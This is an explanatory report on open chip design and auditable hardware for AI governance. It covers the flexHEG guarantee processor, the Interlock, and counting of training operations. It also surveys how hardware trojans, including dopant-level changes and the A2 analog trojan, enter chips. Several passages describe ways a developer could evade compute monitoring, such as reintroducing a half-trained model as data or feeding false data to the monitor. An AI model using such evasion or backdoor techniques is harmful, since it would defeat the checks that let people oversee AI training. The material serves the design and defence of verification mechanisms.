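# Open chip design as a basis for auditable hardware in AI governance

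## How is a chip designed and made, and what would it mean to audit one?

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries a circuit of transistors and metal wiring. The largest chips have billions of transistors. Engineers design the circuit on computers as a series of files, and a factory builds it from the last file. Open chip design means publishing some or all of those files so that outsiders can read them, test them and perhaps reproduce the design. Its supporters have mostly wanted to make chip design cheaper and easier to learn. AI governance has added another reason, because some proposals rely on chips that report or limit how their owners use computing power, and rival states would have to trust those chips.

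Several firms usually share the work of designing and making a chip. The OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* divides this work into design, wafer fabrication, and a last stage of assembly, testing and packaging. A "fabless" firm designs chips but owns no factory. It sends its designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies, and a packaging firm then cuts up the finished wafers, encloses the pieces and tests them.

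### From source code to finished chip

Ibex, a small 32-bit processor core, is a convenient block to follow. Its source is public, and OpenTitan, an open security chip design, uses it as its processor. The tutorial for OpenROAD, an open-source chip layout program, takes Ibex from source code to finished layout. A commercial block would go through the same steps, but mostly out of public view.

| Step | Who does it | What passes on | Can outsiders normally see it? |
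|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the source code (RTL) | Design firm, partly with licensed blocks | Verilog or SystemVerilog files | No, unless the firm publishes them |
| Synthesis | Design firm | Netlist | No |
| Placement and routing | Design firm or a contractor | Layout, usually a GDSII file | No |
| Final checks | Design firm, with the foundry's rule files | The same layout, now approved | No |
| Mask making | Foundry or a specialist mask maker | Patterned plates | No |
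| Wafer fabrication | Foundry | Wafers | No |
| Packaging and testing | Packaging firm | Packaged chips | Only the chip itself, once on sale |
| Key loading | Chip maker's equipment on the test floor | Chip with secret keys, plus a certificate | The certificate, never the keys |

Register-transfer level (RTL) code looks like software but describes hardware. It specifies registers, which hold values, and the logic that computes their next values at each tick of a clock. Engineers simulate the RTL at length before going further, because they can't patch a mistake in finished silicon. They seldom write all of it themselves, since design firms license ready-made blocks such as processor cores, memories and USB interfaces. The OECD notes that these blocks often remain proprietary to the vendor, so a firm that wanted to publish its whole design might lack the right to do so.

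Synthesis software turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from a fixed set of standard cells. OpenLane's *Using PDKs* describes a standard cell as a small silicon pattern for one basic function, such as a logical AND, whose timing and other properties are already known. The software also restructures the logic to make it smaller or faster, so a person who knows the RTL well may recognise little in the netlist.

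The cells usually come with the process design kit (PDK), a set of files in which a foundry describes what it can manufacture. These files include transistor models, rules for drawing shapes, and cell libraries. Each foundry has a separate PDK for every process it offers. According to a 2026 article by Jeffrey McGuire, written with support from NLnet, a foundation that funds open technology, all commercially relevant PDKs were under non-disclosure agreements until 2019. The same article gives Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA a combined 75 to 90 percent of the market for electronic design automation (EDA), the software used to get from RTL to layout.

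Placement and routing turn the netlist into geometry. VLSIDA's *OpenROAD Flow Scripts (ORFS) and OpenROAD* lists the stages in order. The software first places the macros, which are ready-made blocks of fixed size such as memories, and lays down the power lines. Then it places the gates, builds the network that carries the clock signal, draws the wires and fills the gaps. Finally, it merges the library's drawings of the cells into the design. This late step matters to an auditor because the software has worked with outlines of the cells and macros until then, and the transistors inside them come from the library, whoever supplied it.

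The whole run takes about eight minutes for Ibex on an eight-core computer with 16 GB of memory. OpenROAD's tutorial targets a 130 nm process from the American foundry SkyWater and produces a die of about 0.8 by 0.8 millimetres, with 30 percent of its core area in use.

The design goes through final checks, called "sign-off", before the foundry accepts the file. A design-rule check confirms that the shapes obey the foundry's limits, such as those on width and spacing. A layout-versus-schematic check extracts the transistors and connections from the drawing and compares them with the netlist. Timing analysis checks whether signals arrive within one clock period. The slowest path in the tutorial's Ibex misses its 17.4-nanosecond target by about one nanosecond, so the core would need a slightly slower clock.

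According to NLnet's article, foundries generally insist on a proprietary program such as Siemens's Calibre for the last check. *Lifetime-Aware Design for Item-Level Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2025) describes a small processor for a flexible, non-silicon technology. Its designers did all the layout with open tools but still needed commercial software for the design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks, because open tools did not yet support the foundry's rule files. Open tools are better supported at IHP, a German research foundry with an open PDK. IHP (2025) reported that its open rule files covered 85 percent of the design rules.

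The layout then goes to a mask maker, which turns it into photomasks, plates with opaque and clear areas. Light passing through the clear areas exposes a light-sensitive film on the wafer. Some foundries make their own masks and others buy them from merchant suppliers, according to Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine. The mask pattern differs from the layout because light blurs at these sizes. Photronics, a mask maker, defines optical proximity correction as a technique that compensates for the blurring, so that the pattern on the wafer keeps the edges the designer intended. According to Semiconductor Digest, masks stopped being scaled copies of the printed pattern at the 180 nm generation, which came before even the old 130 nm process in the Ibex example.

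The foundry then builds the chip layer by layer, repeatedly depositing material, exposing it through a mask, etching and implanting ions. According to the OECD, this stage accounts for nearly two-thirds of the industry's capital spending, which helps explain why so few firms do it at the leading edge. Processes are named after a length, such as 130 nm, that once roughly matched the size of their smallest features. The leading edge is now at 3 nm and below, where the Taiwanese foundry TSMC dominates. Most chips in cars and household appliances still come from older processes with larger features, called mature nodes.

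Testing and key loading overlap. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes a procedure in which a test machine unlocks each chip while it is still on the wafer, calibrates its analog parts and burns an identifier into one-time fuses. The chip can then travel locked to the packaging firm, where another machine tests it again, switches it into its production state and gives it an identity. Either the chip generates its own secrets, or a hardware security module (a hardened computer for handling keys) generates and injects them. The chip's public key is then placed in a certificate signed with the chip maker's key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, for another open security design, describes a similar sequence. OpenTitan's designers do not trust the foundry or the packaging firm with these secrets, but they assume that the two will not collude to defeat the step that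 authenticates the chip.

The keys belong to a root of trust, the small security circuit that checks a device's first software and holds its secrets. One definition in the *roots of trust* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". A device needs this starting point because code can't be relied on to verify itself, as Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) points out. In secure boot, instructions fixed in read-only memory check the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, that firmware checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. Attestation is a signed statement by the device about its identity and the software it is running. In the scheme described in OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the certificate holds hashes (short fingerprints) of the early boot code, and anyone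 who receives it can trace the signature back to the chip maker's key. The signature carries no information about the circuit, so a chip with an altered circuit and a genuine key could produce the same statement.

### Four things people call "open"

An open instruction set is the most limited form of openness in chip design. RISC-V, the best known, is a public specification of the commands a processor understands. Anyone may build a processor to that specification and keep its RTL secret. Published RTL is separate and need not involve an instruction set. For example, an encryption circuit with no processor in it can have public source code. Open tools are EDA programs whose source code is public. An open PDK is one that the foundry releases without a non-disclosure agreement.

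Chips exist with most combinations of open and closed parts. Occamy is a 432-core processor from ETH Zurich with an open instruction set and published RTL. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team produced Occamy's layout with Synopsys software for a closed 12 nm process, using standard cells from Arm and a memory interface from Rambus. That interface takes up a quarter of each die, so someone reading the published source would not see a good part of the chip.

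Open tools can work with a closed PDK. In *The OpenROAD Project*, Kahng and Spyrou show a 12 nm layout that OpenROAD produced for BlackParrot, an open processor design, using cells and memories from Arm. OpenROAD's documentation lists support for processes from Intel, TSMC and GlobalFoundries whose files the project cannot distribute. Commercial tools can also work with an open PDK. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025) compares open and commercial tools on identical RTL, using IHP's open PDK for both.

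Basilisk, also from ETH Zurich, has all four. *Basilisk* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes a 34-square-millimetre chip, made in IHP's 130 nm process, that runs Linux on a single RISC-V core at 62 MHz at its normal voltage. It was still the largest design of its kind in late 2026, according to *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026). Making a chip fully open today therefore means giving up roughly the difference in capability between Basilisk and Occamy, and even more compared with a commercial AI chip.

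Much of that cost comes from the PDKs. The open ones that Scheffler and colleagues list for real factories go no smaller than 55 nm, and they point out that designers cannot fix this because only the advanced foundries can release their own files. The Chinese foundry ICsprout released the 55 nm kit as a preview in October 2025 and banned its use for commercial mass production. OpenROAD also supports ASAP7, an open 7 nm kit, but it is a realistic research model that no foundry manufactures to. Even a fully open PDK describes only what a foundry can make and leaves out the manufacturing recipe, which the foundry keeps private.

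### What an auditor would have to establish

"Auditable" is about as ambiguous as "open". A claim that a chip is auditable could answer any of three questions, and evidence for one answer is mostly useless for the others.

To check that a chip's source code (RTL) does what its designers claim, an auditor needs the code and a specification to compare it with. For most security chips, auditors have had neither. Even a customer as large as Google had little or no access to the source of the off-the-shelf roots of trust it began shipping in 2009. When the RTL is published, an outsider can read it, simulate it and repeat the designers' own tests. OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites more than 40,000 regression tests a night, with coverage (how much of the design the tests exercise) above 90 percent. High coverage is good evidence against ordinary mistakes, but weaker evidence against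 a hardware trojan (a deliberate hidden change) that activates only on one rare input.

The most direct way to check that a layout matches its source is to run the same RTL through the same tools and see whether the same file comes out. Anyone with a decent computer can try this for Ibex, but OpenROAD's tutorial warns that results vary between releases, so the auditor must know the exact version and settings. Kourzanov and Anmol (2026), in *Reproducibility in open-source RISC-V HW flows*, argue that engineers anywhere should be able to replicate a hardware flow's output bit for bit. So far they have packaged the simulation and testing of one processor in this way, and leave the steps that produce a layout to future work.

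An auditor can also check each link in the chain separately. Equivalence-checking software tests whether the netlist computes the same thing as the RTL, and the layout-versus-schematic check tests whether the drawing matches the netlist. Either route gets much harder when the tools and the PDK are closed, because the auditor then needs the foundry's consent and a software licence, and must take the vendor's program on trust. According to NLnet's article, people in the industry quote around a million euros per engineer per year for such a licence, before discounts.

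Open files help much less in checking whether the silicon matches the layout. Scheffler, Sauter and colleagues (2024) write in *Basilisk* that open RTL, tools and PDKs enable a "fully auditable supply chain", but they specify that they mean from RTL to layout. The foundry returns a physical chip, which someone must measure before a program can compare it with a file. The published layout shows the auditor what should be there, though the printed shapes will never match the drawn ones exactly. The most thorough method is to strip the chip and photograph it layer by layer, but this destroys the chip, so the chips in use cannot have been checked this way.

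## What do AI governance proposals ask of a chip that rivals can check?

Most regulation of AI companies does not require such an audit. A government that wants to know how much computing power a company used to train a model can ask the cloud provider that rented out the machines. The provider has billing records and must obey the government's laws. Rival states have no equivalent third party to ask. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that there may be no organisation that every party to an international agreement would trust to examine its AI programme in depth.

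If two states let each other's inspectors read their training code and logs, they would reveal the secrets each is trying to protect. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, warn that this could even make the race worse by transferring technology between them. Existing law offers little to build on. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary scheme all rely on computing figures that developers report themselves, and none set up an independent technical way to check them.

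Chips are an attractive thing to check because they are physical. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips called accelerators, which only a few companies can make. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules aimed at them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

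Cryptography could in principle verify a computation without special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets one party show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. But IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. The usual alternative is a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that can sign statements about the code running in it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes these environments as fast but notes that their users must trust the hardware vendor. Proposals for auditable chips try to keep the speed without requiring users to trust the vendor.

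### The flexHEG design

The most detailed proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, came up with the concept, and *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) gave an early account of it. A three-part report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder, followed in April 2025.

Dalrymple first imagined a device that would enforce agreed rules by itself and never report to anyone. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions could not do this. For instance, a chip can't observe malicious intent, because the same computation might find a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it. They therefore broadened the concept to include devices that only help one party (the Prover) make claims about its computing that another party (the Verifier) can believe.

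The first of the design's two main components is a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer that monitors an accelerator and checks its activity against agreed rules. It uses a private key to sign statements such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train", while the supporting details stay on the device. A root of trust already attests to the software a device has loaded, and the guarantee processor extends this to the work the device has done.

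A secure enclosure protects the guarantee processor, the accelerator and its memory from anyone with tools and physical access. Its walls might contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes if someone cuts it. In the full design, the device responds to a breach by erasing its keys, so it can no longer sign anything. The enclosure must also let out the accelerator's heat, which is up to 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200.

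If the guarantee processor only monitors the accelerator from the side, for example from an expansion slot, the accelerator's owner might feed it false data. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put a component, called an "Interlock", on the path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the Interlock, so it can treat the accelerator as a black box. It can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it, which lets the guarantee processor identify which accelerators are working together.

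Their favoured location for the Interlock is the network interface controller (NIC), which connects accelerators to the rest of the data centre. Outsiders can replace the NIC more easily than they can change the accelerator, and Amazon already puts its own NICs in Nvidia systems. However, the 72 accelerators in Nvidia's NVL72 racks exchange data over separate connections called NVLink, which bypass the NIC. An Interlock in the NIC would presumably have to treat a whole rack as one unit, with an enclosure around the rack.

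### Counting the operations in a training run

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is a rough proxy for its capability, and the EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵. Suppose two states agree to train no model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could cheat by claiming that most of a data centre is serving customers when all of it is training one model, or by reporting one long training run as several unrelated ones.

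Petrie and Aarne propose to count every operation that could have influenced a result:

1. The operator turns each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. The accelerator's Interlock then creates a new session number for itself and sets its count to zero.
2. The Interlock adds to this count as its accelerator works.
3. When the accelerator sends data elsewhere, the Interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every session that contributed to the data and the count for each.
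4. The receiving Interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

The total for any result is the sum of the counts in its log. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's log now has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which adds up to 3,000. With a single running total, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and counted its first 2,000 operations twice. The log is small, at about 30 megabytes for a million accelerators.

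A developer could evade the count by saving a half-trained model, ending the session, and bringing the model back into the cluster disguised as training data. To prevent this, the Interlock records a hash of incoming data, and an auditor who has inspected the same data can later confirm that people produced it. Another option is to admit only data whose hash was recorded months earlier. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ through repeated restarts would take at least 30 months.

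When training ends, the device can sign the full log or a simpler statement that the total was below the limit. An operator could also account for all the computing capacity in a data centre to show that none was left for a secret training run.

The second step is the weak point. Petrie and Aarne assume that an Interlock can count its own accelerator's operations accurately, and suggest that it could use the accelerator's performance counters, the instructions sent to it, or its power consumption. The counters are part of the closed chip that one side may distrust. Ansari notes that those on Nvidia's H100 are accessible through firmware and that Nvidia meant them for debugging, so they are weak evidence against a determined cheat.

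### How fast the auditable part has to be

A guarantee processor could instead repeat a random sample of the accelerator's work and compare the results. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators divide their arithmetic among 192 units called streaming multiprocessors. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be as fast as one of these units, though they think a slower one could work.

At that speed, the guarantee processor could recheck about one result in 192. If it chooses results at random, it has about a 0.5 percent chance of missing every falsified result when the accelerator falsifies 1,000, and about a 59 percent chance when the accelerator falsifies 100. Sampling is therefore likely to detect the large-scale cheating that a limit on training is meant to stop, but it could easily miss a few altered results. It also depends on the guarantee processor receiving genuine inputs, and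 a skilled attacker might be able to falsify the data it reads from the accelerator's memory.

The second requirement is to encrypt and authenticate network traffic as it passes. Modern network interface cards handle up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, and Petrie and Aarne want a clear path to at least that rate. For comparison, they estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 percent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11 percent.

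Today's fully open chips fall far short of these figures. Basilisk, for example, runs at 62 MHz, so at 800 gigabits per second about 1,600 bytes would arrive in each clock cycle. Rechecking is harder still, because 1/192 of even the older H100's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic is about 10 trillion operations per second, or more than 160,000 per Basilisk cycle. Specialised circuits would narrow the gap, but a 130 nm chip is unlikely to close it.

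One way around this is to have a small, auditable processor control the keys and read samples from a buffer while conventional hardware in the NIC encrypts the traffic. An auditor could then study all of the small processor, but would need some other reason to trust the fast hardware. Authenticating only randomly chosen blocks of data takes less computation, but it leaves the traffic readable and gives an attacker some chance of altering a block unnoticed.

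More ambitious guarantees, such as showing that a developer had not used a certain training method, would require the devices to record which operations they performed and how data moved between them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 accelerators would add about a gigabyte per second to such a record. No single device could hold the full record for long, so the devices would have to analyse it jointly, and the methods for doing so still need substantial research.

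### Three goals about trust

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals. Most concern security, cost, or compatibility with existing data centres, but three are about whether anyone should trust the device:

- It has no backdoors for secret surveillance or control.
- It has no intentional security flaws that would let insiders evade the guarantees.
- Third parties can verify that it works as expected.

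The ban on surveillance and control backdoors mainly protects the Prover, which would be placing a device approved by its rival next to its most sensitive computers. The device might leak data or stop the accelerators on a hidden signal. It might also introduce small errors that slow research, much as the Stuxnet malware quietly sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. The ban on intentional flaws mainly protects the Verifier. A state that helped design the enclosure, for example, could leave it vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. Without third-party verification, each side would have to take the designers' word that they had met the other two goals.

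In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) is stricter about the owner's rights. No future firmware update should be able to turn the device into a tool of covert surveillance, and every core function should work on a machine that receives data but has no physical way to send any out. Dalrymple would let a governing authority block certain computations, but only under policies it has disclosed.

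The argument for open source is that the two states have no inspector whom both trust to examine a secret design and vouch for it, so each has to examine the design itself, as do any other states that rely on the agreement. A closed design would make the vendor the trusted party. Petrie and colleagues therefore conclude that the devices would have to be "fully open source and auditable". They suggest extending OpenTitan or Caliptra to make the guarantee processor. It would be much smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and publishing its design need not expose the accelerator maker's trade secrets.

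Openness has drawbacks, though. Some software for spotting forbidden workloads works best when developers don't know what it looks for, and an agreement that relies on open mechanisms can't keep that secret. Makers of secure enclosures also tend to treat secrecy as part of the defence. Petrie and Aarne found four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, that have the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware, but they found little public information about how any of the four resist tampering.

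Publishing a chip's design would not settle every doubt. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that very suspicious states might insist on jointly designing some components from scratch, especially the enclosure, because physical defences are harder to verify mathematically than a processor's logic. The proposal also relies on random inspections of finished chips.

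### What an auditor could inspect in each version

Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to add guarantees to an accelerator, and they differ greatly in how much an outsider could examine.

| Version | Where the checks run | What an auditor could inspect | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | A block on the accelerator's main chip or circuit board | The block's design, if the maker publishes it | The rest of the accelerator, including how it connects to the block |
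| Retrofitted hardware | A separate chip or replacement NIC | Potentially the whole design, and sample chips | The data that the accelerator supplies |
| Firmware | Processors already inside the accelerator or nearby components | The firmware, if the manufacturer shares it | The closed chip that runs it, and the manufacturer's signing key |
| Software | The server's main processor, inside a trusted execution environment | The program and its signed logs | The processor makers' hardware and keys |

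Integrated hardware protects best against tampering, since an attacker would struggle to alter signals that never leave the chip. But if the guarantee functions are spread throughout the accelerator, outsiders could hardly audit them without seeing the accelerator's design too. Keeping those functions in a separate block, whose design the maker could publish, would make an audit more practical.

A retrofitted device is easier to audit because its design can be open from the start, and inspectors could take samples apart without learning anything about the accelerator. It is also easier for an attacker to disconnect, so it relies more on the enclosure.

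Firmware would run on closed hardware. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 RISC-V cores on each GPU, and some of them could run guarantee checks. The cores' designs are generally proprietary, so an auditor could read all the firmware and still not know exactly what the hardware would do with it. Attackers can also briefly disturb a chip's voltage just as it checks a firmware signature. A chip with no defence against this may accept unauthorised code.

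Software versions already exist in early form. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are building systems that use hardware keys to sign a record of the code and data used in training. Such a record can show that a developer used certain software on a certain machine, but it can't stop the developer from running something else. Petrie and Aarne think this approach may be secure enough for domestic regulation but probably not against a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access to the machines. A rival state would therefore have to take the most on trust with the versions that are quickest to introduce.

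### Detecting violations or preventing them

An agreement could use these devices for verification or enforcement. Under verification, the Prover can still break the rules, but then it can't produce the signed statements that show compliance. Under enforcement, the device blocks forbidden computations.

A state that cheats under a verification agreement has to hide it, since the Verifier would notice an open breach. The enclosure therefore only has to reveal tampering. Seals and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material might be enough if inspectors can visit. Attackers can reportedly defeat some older seals, but doing so unnoticed across a large part of a data centre would be much harder. Each device could also send a frequent "all OK" signal, and inspectors could investigate any device that stopped sending it.

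Enforcement has to work even if a state openly abandons the agreement, puts thousands of experts to work on the chips and ignores the broken seals. The device would then have to disable its accelerator permanently before anyone could disable the guarantees. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that discharge a destructive voltage into the chip, or large numbers of antifuses, which are tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. Engineers could add capacitors to existing hardware, but antifuses would have to be part of the accelerator's design. The sensors would also need a battery, because an attacker could cut the external power.

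Preventing tampering is much harder than leaving evidence of it, and may be out of reach for now. Petrie and Aarne think that states can likely defeat the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. A limit on training can still work if a few devices are compromised, because a large training run needs thousands. Enforcing the limit is harder if a state can openly repeat a successful attack on all its chips. Protecting a secret model is harder still, since a thief might need to break into only one device.

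Enforcement also makes it harder to rule out control backdoors. If a device can shut down an accelerator, a suspicious owner would want proof that nobody could misuse it. The flexHEG design separates the tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. If the device also needs a regularly renewed licence to operate, whoever issues or updates that licence gains power over the owner. A device that only verifies does not give other states this power.

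### How close these mechanisms are to working

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a scale from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". FlexHEG's verifiable claims, hardware off-switches and on-chip counting of operations all fall under "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. A system in which several states must jointly approve a training run is rated "speculative". Remote attestation is "near-term" if it builds on commercial products, but "requires R&D" if it must withstand a state with physical access to the hardware.

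Most of the mechanisms that best suit a multilateral treaty are immature. The main exceptions are physical inspection, which Ansari rates as deployable now, and some controls on the chip supply chain. These ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and classified or proprietary work may be further along. Still, nobody had built the full flexHEG design or tested it against physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures power from outside the accelerator, which is a small part of what an Interlock would do.

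The devices may not need to be perfect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, so that an agreement would not depend on hardware alone. Ansari likewise argues that the right standard against states is evidence of tampering, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. State laboratories can probe and rewire individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be economically implausible. Ansari sees a more serious danger in the supply chain, where a single backdoor added during design, manufacture or packaging could end up in every chip of a production run.

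## Where could a hidden change enter a chip?

A state that wanted to plant such a backdoor would have many people it could try to recruit. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, a review of defences against backdoors, says thousands of engineers across organisations and continents may have access to a chip during its creation, including those who write and test the design. According to SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, no single company can see the whole supply chain.

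An auditor working for one of two rival states has to assume the other side may have someone inside any of these firms. Moving production to a friendly country reduces this risk but does not remove it. Matthew Hicks, a hardware security researcher, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that a foundry in the United States would also be exposed, because "there are spies, and there are ways to leverage people."

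Most hardware trojans have a trigger and a payload. The trigger activates the payload only after a rare event, such as a particular input or a long enough delay, so that ordinary tests don't set the trojan off. The payload then leaks information or corrupts a result. In a guarantee processor, it might leak the signing key or change a failed check to a passed one.

### Before the file reaches the foundry

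Someone on the design team can write a trojan into the RTL. An auditor reading the code would see working logic that almost never affects the output. Published RTL helps most against this kind of change, because outsiders can search it with software as well as read it. A program called FANCI flips a wire's value in a sample of perhaps 10,000 cases, counts how often another wire changes in response, and flags wires that rarely have an effect. On a public set of benchmark trojans, it flagged at least one wire in every backdoor, along with some harmless wires.

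Blocks bought from outside vendors are harder to check. A modern chip can contain tens or hundreds of them, many from small teams, and a block can meet its specification while doing something extra. If the vendor keeps the source secret, the published RTL shows only the block's name and connections. The auditor would also need the vendor's source, or at least a netlist.

A subverted design tool could add a trojan to the netlist or layout without changing the RTL. The tool's vendor could do this, as could anyone able to alter the installed copy or the scripts that run it. Rambus, a supplier of chip blocks, notes that recent US defence guidance lists design software and scripts among the possible points of compromise. An auditor can compare the tool's output with published RTL, though the comparison also depends on software. Most laboratory studies of malicious foundries assume that the design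 tools are uncompromised.

A dishonest foundry or library supplier could provide a cell whose transistors behave differently from its description. The RTL does not describe transistors, so publishing it would not expose the change. An auditor would have to examine the drawings of the cells.

An attacker can exploit look-alike cells even in a library that nobody has tampered with. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) compared cells from four manufacturing processes between 90 and 28 nm, using electron-microscope images taken from the back of the chip. Every library had cells that looked the same or nearly the same but had different, usually opposite, functions. The smallest process had markedly more of them. By swapping such cells, the researchers designed a backdoor in Ibex that gives a program privileges it should not have. Their result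 applies to this type of image, and a more sensitive method might tell some of the cells apart. Designers can also avoid the problem by identifying and excluding the look-alike cells, with little effect on area or speed. If the library is open, an auditor could check that they had done so.

Several parties handle the layout. A design firm may hire an outside company to produce it, and Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers assume in *Integrity at Every Link* that this company has full access to the design and works without the owner's oversight. An intruder could alter the finished file on its way to the foundry or in the foundry's storage. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one foundry employee with file access could swap cells without help from anyone else there. The auditor would see added or swapped cells only in the copy of the file that the mask maker used.

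*A Pragmatic Methodology for Blind Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2022) shows how an attacker who has only the layout can insert trojans, so keeping the RTL secret would not stop this kind of attack.

### In the factory and after it

Mask makers and foundry engineers can change the shapes on a mask, and foundry engineers can also change how the factory processes the wafer. Neither kind of change would appear in the RTL, netlist or layout. Comparing the silicon with a published layout could catch some of these changes, but it could miss those that leave every visible wire in place.

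Packaging firms have less opportunity to alter a circuit. In the NIST white paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) conclude that trojans can enter a chip only before packaging. They still treat testing as critical, because a compromised test house could pass chips it should reject.

That conclusion fits a package with a single piece of silicon better than newer designs that combine several pieces, called chiplets. These may sit on an interposer, a base layer that connects them. *InterPUF* (2026) warns that the interposer concentrates the attack surface, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Security Now Depends On Widening Supply Chain* adds that chiplets bring in more companies and new vulnerabilities. A packaging firm might therefore add or replace a chiplet, or use an altered interposer, without changing the circuit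 that the auditor has studied. Someone could also swap the finished chip during shipping.

| Stage | Who has access | What an auditor might find | Would publishing the RTL expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL | Designers and verification engineers | Logic that almost never affects the output | Yes, if someone looks hard enough |
| Bought-in blocks | Block vendors and the engineers who integrate the blocks | An undocumented function inside a block | Only if the block's source is public too |
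| Design tools | Tool vendors and people who maintain the installation or scripts | A netlist or layout that does not match the RTL | Not by itself, but it provides a reference |
| PDK and cell libraries | Foundry and library suppliers | A cell that does not do what its description promises | No |
| Layout and file transfer | Layout contractors, staff with file access, intruders | Extra or exchanged cells | Not by itself; the auditor also needs the netlist and layout |
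| Masks and wafer processing | Mask makers and foundry engineers | Extra shapes in the silicon, or altered transistors under correct wiring | No |
| Packaging and testing | Packaging firms, test houses and shippers | An added or replaced chiplet, an altered interposer, or a different chip | No |

Two demonstrations explain why researchers worry so much about the foundry, even when the design it receives is honest.

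### A trojan with no extra wires

Factories make transistors by adding traces of other elements to regions of the silicon, a process called doping. The choice of element determines whether positive or negative charges carry the current. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), which extends work presented in 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues changed the type of doping in parts of a few transistors so that some logic gates gave the same output whatever their input. They added no transistors and left all the wiring as designed.

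Researchers showed how a trojan could weaken a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator should produce numbers with 128 unpredictable bits, but the trojan let an attacker choose a smaller number. With 32 bits, someone who knew about the trojan would have only about four billion possibilities to try, which a computer can do quickly. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and NIST's statistical tests of randomness. If a guarantee processor used it to create a signing key, the attacker could work out the key and forge the device's statements.

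An auditor can therefore find that every wire matches the published layout and still have a compromised chip. Comparing the chip with a supposedly clean sample doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor would have to inspect the sample in the same way. Becker and colleagues expected their change to escape optical inspection, but Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, used an electron microscope and a focused ion beam to make the different types of doping visible on a test chip. Dorschel and colleagues still expect good doping-sensitive images of an entire chip to be costly and difficult to obtain.

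### A trojan with one extra gate

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) instead adds an analog circuit, which can be as small as a single gate, to the empty space in a finished layout. The circuit builds up charge during an unusual pattern of activity, and the charge leaks away in normal use. Once there is enough charge, the circuit changes the processor bit that determines whether a program has full privileges.

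The team fabricated a chip with this trojan in the OR1200, an open-source processor. A program with no special privileges could trigger the trojan by producing the right activity, while a range of ordinary benchmark programs did not trigger it. They write that the chip was the first openly malicious processor.

Checking the RTL can't reveal A2, because the foundry adds it afterwards. Simulating the altered layout would also be difficult, because digital simulators don't model the build-up of charge and an analog simulation of the whole attack would be impractically slow. Tests on the finished chip are unlikely to produce the trigger by chance. Physical inspection is the auditor's best hope, since A2 leaves extra material in the silicon, but the amount is very small.

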